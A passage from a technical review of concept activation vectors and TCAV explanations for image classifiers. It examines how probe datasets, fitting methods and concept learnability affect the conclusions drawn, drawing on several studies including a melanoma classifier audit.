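Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method in only one setting because, they say, there were no other suitable probe datasets, so their TCAV result comes from one network, one layer and one pair of collections. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) came closest to replicating this result in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, which compared Pascal with Wikimedia Commons, a public archive of images and other media. They found the Commons images through Wikidata, a database that records what things are and how they relate, so a search for "cat" also returns images of particular breeds.

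They built CAVs for "bicycle", "bottle", "cat", "potted plant" and "sheep" from each collection. They tested data2vec, a transformer, both as originally pretrained and after further training on ImageNet. Each CAV normally used 200 concept images and 200 negatives from the same collection. Every concept therefore had a base rate of 50% in both collections, so a difference in the concept's own base rate can't explain any disagreement.

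The CAVs from the two collections had a cosine similarity of 0.15–0.35 in the pretrained network and 0.2–0.5 in the further trained one. When Tětková and colleagues kept the concept images and changed only the negatives, the similarity was 0.7–0.85. Replacing the whole collection thus changed the CAVs much more than redrawing the negatives, but the CAVs were still related. In the pretrained network, the average similarity was 0.22 between CAVs for different sports, 0.39 between those for different fruits, and 0.09 between those for unrelated concepts. Two CAVs for "cat" from different collections may therefore be no more similar than a CAV for apples and one for berries.

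They also applied the classifiers trained on Wikimedia images to Pascal images, which the earlier study did not do. In later layers, accuracy on Pascal images was 65–85% for the pretrained network and 73–97% for the further trained one, compared with 80–90% on Wikimedia images. The classifiers recognised the concept in Pascal images fairly well, even though a classifier trained on those images would have pointed in quite a different direction.

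This is better than one would expect from the similarities alone. If the activations of both groups were normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, a classifier with 85% accuracy would separate the group means by 2.07 standard deviations. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the best one would reduce the separation to a quarter of that, or 0.52 standard deviations, and the accuracy to about 60%. But real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A weight on a unit that hardly varies changes the CAV's direction while barely changing how it ranks images. The weight can still affect the concept sensitivity, which depends on the gradient and not on how much the unit varies.

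The low similarities that Ramaswamy and colleagues found may therefore exaggerate how differently the classifiers judge images. They measured each CAV's AUC only on the dataset it was learned from, so it is unknown how well their "sofa" CAV from ADE20k would find sofas in Pascal.

The comparison of real and generated images by Astolfi and colleagues gave a third result, with higher similarities:

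| Study | The two sources | Negatives | Method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ADE20k and Pascal | From each source | Logistic regression | Mean 0.09 |
| Tětková and colleagues | Wikimedia and Pascal | From each source | Linear classifier trained to leave a margin | 0.15–0.5 |
| Astolfi and colleagues | Real and generated images | Shared | Difference of means | Mean 0.54–0.59 |

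Shared negatives probably explain part of the gap. If the concept images from both sources are close-ups and the negatives are not, both CAVs partly encode "close-up", which makes them more alike. The method of computing the CAVs may matter too, because a trained classifier can give large weights to units that vary little, while the difference of means cannot. The table shows that 0.09 is not a typical value for two sources of the same concept, but it does not show how much each factor contributes, because the studies also used different networks, layers and concepts.

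### Matching the probe dataset to the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from their results that an explanation applies only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. They recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. Their reasoning is plausible because a network learns from its training images which features occur together, and a probe dataset with a similar mixture of scenes produces activations similar to those from training. If the probe images are very different, the concept classifier may find a direction that separates the concept in a part of the activation space where images of the class being explained never lie.

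Ramaswamy and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how close a probe dataset is to the model's training data. They ran the scene classifier on each probe dataset, reset its final layer and trained a new one to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer agreed with the original in 75.7% of cases for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. They take this as a sign that ADE20k is closer to Places365 than Pascal is, though still not close. In a similar test on a bird classifier, with probe images that resembled its training images, the agreement was 89.3%.

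The measure partly reflects the size of the probe dataset. The original final layer is linear, so a linear layer can reproduce the predictions perfectly. The new layer fell short because the probe images did not contain enough information to find that solution. If Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same splits as before, they trained the new layer on about 32 images per scene class for ADE20k and 17 for Pascal. A small dataset would give poor results on this test even if its images came from Places365.

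The experiment also does not show that closer probe datasets give better explanations. Nobody knows which concepts the scene classifier uses, so the two sets of CAVs cannot be checked against them. Because the two sets disagree, at least one is a poor guide to those concepts, and possibly both are.

Kim and colleagues let users define concepts with "new, user-provided data", and this freedom was much of TCAV's appeal. Strictly following the advice to match the training data would also take that freedom away. For example, a close-up of striped cloth is a natural choice for defining "striped" but a poor match for a collection of photographs of whole animals. The analyst would also have to know what the training data was, which is often impossible for a network that someone else trained.

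Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the advice is "easier said than done", because few large datasets have concept labels. Researchers mostly have to choose between Broden and a collection of labelled birds, and Ramaswamy and colleagues call for more diverse probe datasets. They warn that labelling the training images themselves, which would give a perfect match, may lead to overfitting.

Newer sources make concept examples easier to obtain. Tětková and colleagues found 31,158 images for "cat" on Wikimedia Commons, compared with 1,080 in Pascal. Astolfi and colleagues needed 5–10 minutes to generate the images for a concept on a desktop computer, and about $150 to generate all their images with a commercial generator. Images from either source won't resemble a particular network's training data unless someone selects or prompts for ones that do.

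Even a probe dataset that perfectly matches the training data has a drawback, because it reproduces the same correlations. Nicolson and colleagues used a synthetic dataset in which only triangles could be red. The concept images matched the training images, and the high score for "red" was probably misleading. To find out whether a network relies on red or on triangles, an analyst needs a probe dataset with red objects that aren't triangles, which the training data does not contain.

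The conclusion that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset also supports choosing a probe dataset that matches the images the analyst wants to explain, rather than the training images. The two recommendations agree when a network is used on the same kind of images it was trained on, but they conflict if someone uses the scene classifier on snapshots of people at home. ADE20k seems closer to the training images, but Pascal, which has people and animals on beds, may be closer to those snapshots.

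## Whether a different direction means a different conclusion

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe concept activation vectors (CAVs) as TCAV's explanations, so two nearly perpendicular CAVs for "sofa" count as conflicting explanations. But people who use TCAV usually read the score, which depends on the CAV only through the signs of its dot products with the gradients. Those signs can match for very different directions and differ for similar ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared directions and AUCs but not TCAV scores, so the low similarities they found don't establish whether an analyst would have reached different conclusions with ADE20k than with Pascal.

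### What counts as a low similarity

One baseline is the cosine similarity of two random directions. The squared entries of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so if its direction is random, each squared entry averages 1/d. Its cosine similarity with any fixed direction behaves like one of its entries, so the typical size is 1/√d. This is 0.044 for the 512 units in Ramaswamy and colleagues' layer, and 0.002 for a layer with 200,704 units. A similarity of 0.087 is about twice the typical chance value in the small layer and nearly 40 times the typical chance value in the large one.

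Unrelated concepts provide a stricter baseline than random vectors, because the activations of real pictures vary mostly along a limited number of directions and CAVs for different concepts therefore tend to overlap more. In a ResNet-50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.086 between classifier CAVs for different objects, and 0.206 between difference-of-means CAVs. Single pairs of classifier CAVs ranged from −0.37 for "sky" and "toilet" to 0.54 for "countertop" and "toilet". Ramaswamy and colleagues found an average of 0.087 for the same concept in two datasets, which is about the same as the average between classifier CAVs for different objects in this other network. The comparison is rough because the layers and training sets differ.

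At the other end of the scale, a similarity of 1 is not a realistic target. Because of sampling noise, even two random halves of a single dataset give different CAVs. Suppose that r₁ is the expected similarity of two independent CAVs from dataset 1, each with as many pictures as the CAV under study, and r₂ is the same for dataset 2. For difference-of-means CAVs, the same reasoning as for two draws from one source gives

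cos(v₁, v₂) ≈ cos(δ₁, δ₂) × √(r₁ r₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the directions that unlimited pictures would give. In the earlier invented example with 30 concept pictures, r was 0.35. Two datasets with exactly the same δ would then produce CAVs with a similarity of only 0.35, and an observed 0.087 would correspond to 0.25 without noise. If r were 0.9 for both, the observed 0.087 would correspond to 0.097, and sampling noise would explain almost none of the disagreement.

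An analyst who estimates r by splitting a dataset in half has to correct for the smaller sets. If the CAVs from the two halves have a similarity of h, the similarity for full-size sets is about 2h/(1 + h). A similarity of 0.5 between the halves therefore implies an r of about 0.67.

### Different weights for the same concept

Without sampling noise, two classifiers can still have very different weights even if the concept changes the activations in the same way in both datasets. Haufe and colleagues (2013) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one measurement channel records a signal plus a strong disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much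 weight as the first although it contains none of the signal.

The general rule is short. If the activations of the concept pictures and the negatives are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and their means differ by δ, the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

The difference-of-means CAV is δ. It points in the same direction as the classifier's CAV if the noise has equal variance in every unit and is uncorrelated between units. Otherwise the classifier also uses units that the concept does not affect, because they help it cancel noise.

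Suppose a layer has two units, and a concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged in both datasets, so δ = (1, 0). Both units have a variance of 1. The noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8 in dataset A, perhaps because the things that activate them usually appear together in its pictures, and −0.8 in dataset B.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means CAV | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
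| Direction of the classifier weights | (1, −0.8) | (1, 0.8) |
| AUC on its own dataset | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The two weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.36/1.64, or 0.22, while the difference-of-means CAVs have a similarity of 1. With correlations of about 0.92 and −0.92, the similarity of the classifier weights would fall to the level Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Low similarity between classifier CAVs is therefore not evidence that two datasets lead to different conclusions about the concept's effect on the network.

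The TCAV conclusions may still conflict. A gradient of (1, 0.5) gives sensitivities of 0.6 with A's weights and 1.4 with B's, so the signs agree. A gradient of (0.5, 1) gives −0.3 and 1.3, so they conflict. The signs conflict whenever the second entry of the gradient is more than 1.25 times as large as the first in absolute value, which means the class depends mostly on the unit that the concept doesn't affect. Adding the concept to a picture would change only the first unit, so the difference-of-means sensitivity of 0.5 is correct for the gradient (0.5, 1). Dataset A gives the wrong sign because moving along its CAV also lowers the second unit.

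Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this effect on TCAV in *Navigating Neural Space*. In a two-dimensional simulation, they built a linear model whose output does not depend on the concept, so the true sensitivity is zero. As they rotated the direction of the noise, the sensitivity along the classifier CAV changed, but the sensitivity along the difference-of-means CAV stayed at zero.

They also used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, to make ten classes that each depend on one body part, such as the wings. The other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5, with a maximum possible distance of 0.5. Difference-of-means CAVs reached this maximum in all three networks, while classifier CAVs reached it in only one. A score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a CAV with the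 wrong sign for every picture would also reach the maximum. But in one of their heatmaps, for the network VGG16, the noise in the classifier CAV for "wing" outweighed the wing itself and made the total sensitivity negative.

How much this matters for a given CAV depends on how close its weights come to Σ⁻¹δ. Logistic regression with a heavy penalty on large weights gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that the two kinds of CAV were approximately identical with 10 training examples but not with 50. Small training sets may explain why Wenkmann and Garreau, who used at most 300 negatives per CAV, found very similar vectors across methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained on thousands of images with only 512 units, so their classifiers had enough data to fit the correlations in each dataset, unless the penalty they selected was heavy.

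Recomputing the 32 pairs of CAVs as differences of means could test this explanation. If the similarities rose sharply, much of the disagreement would come from how the classifiers handle noise. If the similarities stayed near 0.087, the average concept picture would have to differ between the datasets, for example because of side attributes, which also affect the difference of means.

### When the sign is safe

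Suppose that a gradient g has a positive cosine similarity a with a CAV v₁, so the sensitivity along v₁ is positive. Suppose also that a CAV v₂ from another dataset has a positive cosine similarity c with v₁. The angle between g and v₁ is arccos a, and the angle between v₁ and v₂ is arccos c. The angle between g and v₂ is at most the sum of these two angles, which it reaches when g and v₂ lie on opposite sides of v₁. The sensitivity along v₂ is therefore certain to be positive only if this sum is less than 90 degrees.

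The same condition follows from splitting g and v₂ into a part along v₁ and a part perpendicular to it. For vectors of length 1,

g · v₂ ≥ ac − √(1 − a²) √(1 − c²)

The right side is positive if a²c² > (1 − a²)(1 − c²), which simplifies to

a² > 1 − c²

The table gives the smallest a that guarantees the sign and the chance that the two signs differ if the gradient points in a random direction. That chance is the angle between the two CAVs divided by 180 degrees.

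| Cosine similarity of the CAVs (c) | Sign guaranteed if a exceeds | Chance of opposite signs, random gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 14% |
| 0.54 | 0.84 | 32% |
| 0.22 | 0.98 | 43% |
| 0.08 | 0.997 | 47% |

At c = 0.08, the guarantee holds only if the gradient is almost parallel to the CAV. No realistic gradient will be, because a class score normally depends on many things besides one concept. Even at c = 0.9, the threshold of 0.44 is hard to reach in a layer with hundreds of units, so the bound can confirm very few signs.

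A sign that isn't guaranteed may still agree. The bound assumes that the gradient leans away from v₂ as far as it can, and a random gradient assumes that the class has nothing to do with the concept. Most cases of interest lie between these extremes. In the earlier model of the ADE20k and Pascal CAVs, the part specific to each dataset was 3.2 times as long as the shared part. But in 512 dimensions, a random specific part is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient, so it contributes little to the sensitivity. The shared part contributes in proportion to its cosine similarity with the gradient:

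| Cosine similarity of the gradient and the shared part | Chance that the two signs agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 97% |

In this model, two nearly perpendicular CAVs agree on almost every sign if the gradient has a similarity of 0.3 with the component they share. The gradient's similarity with either full CAV is then only about 0.09, far below the 0.996 that the bound requires.

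The model's weak point is its assumption that the specific parts are random. If they consist of side attributes, a scene classifier probably responds to some of them. For example, people might be common in one dataset's "sofa" pictures and beds in the other's. The gradient for a class such as "bedroom" has a large component along the bed direction, so the specific parts would affect the sign of the directional derivative much more than the table suggests. Results for classes that don't depend on people or beds would be closer to the table's values.

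In the earlier results for the class "leopard", the CAVs trained on images from the generator Flux were about as far from those trained on real images for "feline" as for "leopard print". The TCAV score hardly changed for "feline" but fell by about half for "leopard print".

Opposite signs are also not equally serious. If an input is borderline with both CAVs, a flipped sign means little. The smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues makes this visible. They divide the sensitivity S of an input by its standard deviation τ, which they estimate from the sampling noise in the CAV, and compute

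Φ(S/τ)

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. If the noise is normal and the analyst starts with no expectation about the sensitivity, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. The class score is the average of Φ(S/τ) over the class's inputs. An input with S/τ of 0.3 in one dataset and −0.3 in the other gets 0.62 and 0.38, so neither dataset gives much evidence about the sign. An input with S/τ of 3 and −3 gets 0.999 and 0.001. The standard TCAV score counts both cases as a complete reversal. Since τ covers only the noise from sampling within one dataset, a change from 0.999 to 0.001 points to a difference between the datasets.

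### Scores from different ways of fitting the CAV

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared scores across a large number of classes in *Probing the Probes*. They built CAVs for "dog" in a ResNet-50 and computed a TCAV score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. They repeated this with several ways of fitting the CAV:

- a logistic regression classifier
- the difference of means
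- a method that matches the CAV to outlines of the dogs in the pictures
- combinations of the classifier and the outline method

With every method, dog breeds scored about 0.7 and most other classes scored close to 0.5. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report that the methods' scores were strongly correlated across classes and differed mostly by a small constant shift, though they base this on a plot and give no correlation coefficient. When they forced each CAV to use the same weight at every position in the image, the shift largely disappeared and the methods' scores became very similar.

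Two methods whose scores correlate highly rank the classes alike, but they can still disagree on which classes a concept helps. If one method scores every class 0.06 higher than another, the correlation is perfect, but a class that scores 0.47 with one method scores 0.53 with the other. An analyst who compares scores with 0.5 could reach opposite conclusions about that class, while one looking for the classes most sensitive to "dog" would find the same classes with either method.

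The result is good evidence that the fitting method matters little for "dog" in this layer, but it doesn't show whether the dataset matters, because every method used pictures from the same source. If the dog pictures often show grass or people, all of the CAVs can pick them up, and their scores will agree partly for that reason. The high scores for primates suggest a shared side attribute of this kind, since they would make sense if part of the "dog" direction represented furry animals in general. Pictures from another dataset could change the side attributes for every method at once, and the methods would still agree with one another.

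Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also used the pictures of dogs as inputs for all 1,000 classes, instead of the usual pictures of each class. Their score for "goldfish" is therefore the share of dog pictures whose "goldfish" output would rise with a small step along the CAV. A new probe dataset would change both the CAV and the inputs here. The scores also depended strongly on the layer, and several late layers had no clear peak for dog breeds, so agreement in one layer may not carry over to another.

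### An experiment that changes only the dataset

To measure how often different datasets lead to different conclusions, a researcher would have to change only the source of the concept pictures and negatives, and keep the network, layer, fitting method, set sizes and class pictures fixed. The comparison of real and generated pictures comes close, but it used the same negatives for both sources. The comparison of two collections of abusive tweets covered only one concept and one output per classifier.

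The 32 concepts that ADE20k and Pascal share would be a natural starting point. For each concept, the researcher would draw two separate sets of equal size from each dataset and build four CAVs. Each CAV would then give a score for every one of the network's 365 scene classes, always with the same pictures of that class. Three kinds of comparison would put the result on a scale:

| CAVs compared | What the agreement measures |
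|---|---|
| Same concept, same dataset | The most agreement that sampling noise allows |
| Same concept, different datasets | The effect of changing the dataset |
| Different concepts, different datasets | The agreement of CAVs that have no concept in common |

For each comparison, the researcher would record how often the sensitivities of individual pictures have the same sign, how closely the scores correlate across classes, and how often two scores lie on opposite sides of 0.5 when both differ significantly from it. The last measure most directly captures conflicting conclusions. If results for the same concept agreed about as well across datasets as within one, the low cosine similarities would have little effect on the conclusions. If the results agreed no better than those for different concepts, an analyst's conclusion would depend mainly on the dataset.

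A first version would need no class pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a layer followed only by a linear step, so the gradient for a scene is its row of weights in that step. The dot product of that row with a concept's CAV gives the sign for that concept and scene, so 32 concepts and 365 scenes would give 11,680 pairs of signs to compare. If the gradients were random relative to the CAVs, about 47% of these pairs would conflict.

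The drawback of this shortcut is that every score in such a layer is 0 or 1, however small the sensitivity. The researcher would have to account for the size of the sensitivities, for example with the smooth score, and repeat the experiment in an earlier layer where gradients vary between pictures. Running it with both logistic regression and the difference of means would also separate conflicts caused by noise in each dataset from those caused by what its pictures show.

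## Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes they explain

A CAV can represent a concept only if the network's activations encode it, whichever dataset supplies the examples. Concept learnability is how well a simple classifier, often called a probe, can predict the concept from those activations. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first learns to recognise beds and then uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this can't be right if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, and they found that many commonly used concepts are harder to learn than the classes they explain.

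### Average precision at a fixed base rate

The comparison needs a measure that treats rare and common labels alike. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a normalised form of average precision (AP). To compute ordinary AP, one sorts all pictures by the classifier's score and moves a cutoff down the list. At each cutoff, recall is the share of the concept's pictures above it, and precision is the share of the pictures above it that show the concept. AP is the precision averaged over the levels of recall, with a maximum of 1. A classifier that orders the pictures at random gets an AP of roughly the concept's base rate, which is about 0.30 for a concept in 30% of the pictures and 0.01 for a concept in 1% of them.

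Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, ran into this problem with programs that locate objects in photographs and attach a confidence to each detection. For category j, the precision at confidence c is

P(c) = R(c) N_j / (R(c) N_j + F(c))

where N_j is the number of objects in the category, R(c) is the recall, and F(c) is the number of false detections with at least that confidence. If two categories have the same recall and the same number of false detections, the one with more objects has the higher precision. Hoiem and colleagues therefore replaced N_j with a constant N, about 743, which is close to the average over their 20 categories:

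P_N(c) = R(c) N / (R(c) N + F(c))

The test data contained 4,528 people and 244 cows. One detector had an average precision (AP) of 0.20 for people and 0.31 for cows. After normalising for this difference in numbers, its AP was 0.07 for people and 0.42 for cows, so people were much harder to detect than the ordinary AP suggested.

Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, adapted the measure to classifiers that judge whole pictures, where one can count the negatives too. With a fixed base rate π, their formula becomes

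precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The true positive rate (TPR) is recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of pictures without the concept that score above the cutoff. A random order makes the two rates equal, so chance precision is π for every concept. When Everingham and colleagues applied this calculation to the results of a 2012 competition, "person" fell from second to thirteenth place among 20 classes.

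Ramaswamy and colleagues set π to the base rate of the classes, which is 1/365 for the scenes of Places365. This makes the measure strict, because it assumes 364 negatives for every positive. A classifier that finds every picture of the concept but also accepts 1% of the other pictures has a precision of only 22%.

The effect is easier to see next to the AUC. Suppose that the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for pictures with and without the concept, and let d′ be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The AUC is then Φ(d′/√2), with Φ as in the smooth TCAV score, and a numerical calculation gives the normalised AP:

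| Separation d′ | AUC | Normalised AP at a base rate of 1/365 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 2.1 | 0.93 | 15% |
| 2.7 | 0.97 | 38% |

In the comparison of ADE20k and Pascal, the ADE20k classifiers had a mean AUC of 0.92, and Ramaswamy and colleagues described those concepts as learned reasonably well. But on this model, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a normalised AP of about 13%, which looks poor.

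### Scores for concepts and classes

To measure learnability, Ramaswamy and colleagues took activations from the penultimate layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and fitted one logistic regression per concept. They included every concept with more than 10 labelled pictures. The classes needed no new classifiers, because the networks under study already predict them. These are the median scores:

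| Concepts and classes | Concepts | Classes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% | 0.27% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% | 0.5% |

The bird images come from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species, and the test covered 112 of its labelled attributes. Under the normal model, the scene medians correspond to an AUC of about 0.89 for concepts and 0.97 for classes. Concepts score lower than classes on both measures, but the gap looks larger in normalised AP, where the scores differ by a factor of five.

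A class could still be explained by the few concepts that are easier than it is. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues turned to Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that writes a network's prediction as a weighted sum of concept directions plus a remainder. For ten randomly chosen scenes, they compared the class with the five concepts that had the largest weights. Five of the scenes show the range, with normalised AP in per cent:

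| Scene | Easier concepts | Harder concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom (43.3) | none | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen (33.9) | none | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Art gallery (27.4) | binder 42.6 | drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Indoor store (20.4) | shanties 72.5 | patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
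| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9 | ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

Of the 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the class they explained, and each of the ten scenes had at least one such concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

The paper's own table shows a problem with this rule, which would leave "bathroom" and "kitchen" with no explanation. It would explain "art gallery" by binders, after excluding paintings, drawings and sculptures, and "indoor store" by shanties. The very high scores of these odd concepts may also be partly luck. A concept with 11 labelled pictures has only about two in a 20% test split, and if both happen to rank near the top, the concept gets an excellent score.

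### Many weak cues can make an easy class

Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability "a necessary (albeit not sufficient) condition" for a correct explanation. It isn't sufficient, since a network can encode a concept without using it, but it is necessary if the network recognises a class by a single concept. For example, a network that recognised bathrooms only by their toilets would miss every bathroom whose toilet it failed to detect, so it could hardly be better at recognising bathrooms than toilets.

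It doesn't hold if the class rests on several concepts. Suppose that a network recognises bathrooms by adding up nine cues, such as taps, tiles and mirrors. Each cue has a score with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0.7 higher in bathrooms than in other scenes, so d′ is 0.7 and the AUC is 0.69. If the nine scores vary independently within each group, their sum has a mean difference of 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 and a standard deviation of √9 = 3. The separation for the class is therefore

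d′ = 6.3 / 3 = 2.1

This gives an AUC of 0.93. The normalised AP is 0.7% for each cue and 15% for the class. An analyst following the proposed rule would reject all nine cues, although the network in this example uses only these cues.

Independence matters a great deal here. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ within each group, the separation of n cues becomes

d′_n = d′ √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

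If the cues have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, nine of them together reach a d′ of only 1.14 and an AUC of 0.79, and adding more such cues cannot raise the AUC above 0.82. Cues in real photographs are surely correlated, since a close-up of a sink shows neither the floor nor the bathtub. Very weak cues are therefore unlikely to account for a class with an AUC of 0.97.

Typical Broden concepts are much stronger cues than these. Under the normal model, the median concept has a d′ of about 1.77 and the median scene has 2.7. Three independent cues with a d′ of 1.77 would combine to 3.07, and six would match the scene if the correlation between cues were ρ = 0.3. This assumes that each cue separates the class as well as the concept's classifier separates the concept. Even if the cues separate the class somewhat less well, the measured gap between concepts and classes is about what one would expect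 from a network that combines a handful of imperfect concepts.

A concept can also be harder to learn than a class because it appears in more varied images. The "toilet" classifier has to find toilets in every kind of picture, including half-hidden ones in the corner of a bedroom, while a bathroom classifier only has to respond to toilets as they look in bathrooms. A fairer version of the test would check whether all the concepts in an explanation together predict the class as well as the network does.

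### Labels, object size and borrowed features

Several things can lower a concept's measured learnability without making the concept less useful to the network. Missing labels are the least obvious. Suppose that a concept appears in 2% of pictures, that annotators overlook it in one of every five of these, and that a classifier ranks every picture with the concept above every picture without it. The overlooked pictures count as mistakes, so the ordinary AP is 0.80. They make up about 0.4% of the supposed negatives, and the normalised AP assumes 364 negatives per positive, so it falls to

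1 / (1 + 364 × 0.0041) ≈ 0.40

The same rate of missed labels would cut a perfect classifier's normalised AP to 11% for a concept that appears in 10% of pictures. Normalisation does not magnify label errors for the scene classes, because their base rate is already 1/365.

People overlook concepts when they label images, though it is unclear how often the annotators of the probe datasets did. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers to mark which concepts appeared in photographs. On average, the workers recognised 72% of the concepts present when they had 8 to check, and 57% when they had 32. They spent a median of 17 seconds per picture on the shorter list, so careful annotators with more time would presumably do better.

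Concepts can also be harder to learn because the objects are small. Hoiem and colleagues found that object size was the best single predictor of how well a detector performs. For one detector, the normalised AP for aeroplanes was 0.02 for the smallest tenth and 0.76 for large ones. Both detectors they studied predate the deep networks that people now explain with TCAV, but a small object still changes only a small part of the activation grid. In a probe dataset of whole scenes, many cups and doorframes fill only a small part of the picture, whereas a scene class describes all of it.

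Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested concepts on activations from an ImageNet network, but compared them with classes from a network trained on those classes. For Broden, they repeated the test with features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, which mostly resolves the concern for that dataset. They report no such check for the birds. Telling one bill shape from another may need details that a network trained on birds keeps but a general-purpose network discards, so the gap between 2.3% and 65.9% probably overstates how hard the attributes are to learn from the bird network's features.

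Even when the right network is tested, the choice of layer matters. The penultimate layer needs to carry only the information that separates the classes, so a network may detect tiles in an earlier layer, use them as evidence for "bathroom" and pass on only the result. A concept that is hard to learn from one late layer may therefore still be used heavily in earlier layers.

### The melanoma classifier

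In the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues, the medically important concepts were the hard ones to learn. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, to separate melanomas from other lesions, reaching an AUC of 0.91. They took 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, from another collection that experts had labelled. They also hand-labelled three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners left by a circular aperture, and dark borders.

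CAVs for the confounders reached accuracies of 80–90%. CAVs for the clinical concepts reached 50–65% against random negatives and somewhat more against images labelled "absent". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the confounders are easier concepts. A dark corner is a large black area in a predictable place, while an irregular streak is a fine detail that takes training to see. Nicolson and colleagues note that the earlier skin-cancer study they followed also reported lower accuracies for the medical concepts.

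An analyst who ranks concepts by accuracy and keeps only the best would be left with rulers, corners and borders. This would discard every clinical concept before testing whether the network used it, so the explanation could mention only artefacts. The audit could not then check whether the network relies on the same concepts as a dermatologist.

Sampling noise also favors easier concepts, even if the analyst discards nothing. As noted earlier, the number of pictures needed for a stable difference-of-means CAV is proportional to tr Σ_C/|δ|², the spread of the concept pictures relative to the squared distance between the two means. If the noise is equal in every direction, a best possible accuracy of 85% means that the two groups lie 2.07 standard deviations apart, and 57.5% means 0.38. The harder concept then needs about 30 times as many pictures for an equally stable CAV. With 70 pictures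 for every concept, the easier concepts get more stable CAVs, which are more likely to produce significant scores.

The confounders often had no significant TCAV score, even though their CAVs were highly accurate. Even after Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the concept images to remove positional bias, the scores for "ruler" pointed in opposite directions in two layers whose CAV accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Accuracy therefore didn't help in deciding which layer's score to trust. The evidence that the network uses dark corners was weak.

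The irregular clinical features, by contrast, had high scores for melanoma in many layers, as a dermatologist would hope. This consistency is only weakly reassuring, because all 30 CAVs for a concept use the same 70 pictures and so share any chance feature of them. Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret the clinical scores.

Their restraint seems right, but it leaves open the main question of what the network uses to reach an AUC of 0.91. It may use the clinical features in a form that a linear classifier with 70 pictures cannot find, or it may use features that no dermatologist has named. The linear classifier's low accuracy doesn't support a conclusion about the concept, so an analyst shouldn't report it as evidence that the network ignores the concept.

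### What a high accuracy leaves open

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish two ways a CAV can miss its concept. The activations may not encode the concept linearly, which makes the classifier inaccurate and alerts the analyst to the problem. The classifier may also learn features that accompany the concept, and it can then be accurate without the analyst noticing anything wrong. Their classifiers trained on false positives were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones, which shows how accurate a classifier can be using accompanying features alone.

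Accuracy on the training pictures is even less informative. Logistic regression perfectly separated 50 concept pictures from 50 negatives for all 148 concepts. With far more units than pictures, a separating boundary almost always exists, whatever the pictures show.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then kept the objects in the test pictures but replaced the backgrounds with random images that did not contain the concept. The average accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, close to guessing. Part of this drop may come from the artificial look of the composites. But the composites still preserved some information about the objects, because the accuracy of a CAV fitted to the objects' outlines fell only from 63% to 59%. The outline method was by far the least accurate of the methods they compared on the original pictures, but the most accurate on the random backgrounds. An analyst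 who chose between the ordinary and outline methods by accuracy on the original pictures would have picked the CAV that depended more on the background.

The same thing happens with networks trained directly on objects. In the Pascal competition, Everingham and colleagues observed that "boat" was among the better classes when programs had to determine whether a picture contained a boat, and among the worst when they had to locate it. They explain this by noting that water indicates a boat is present without showing where it is. A learnability score for "boat" based on whole pictures would partly measure how learnable water is.

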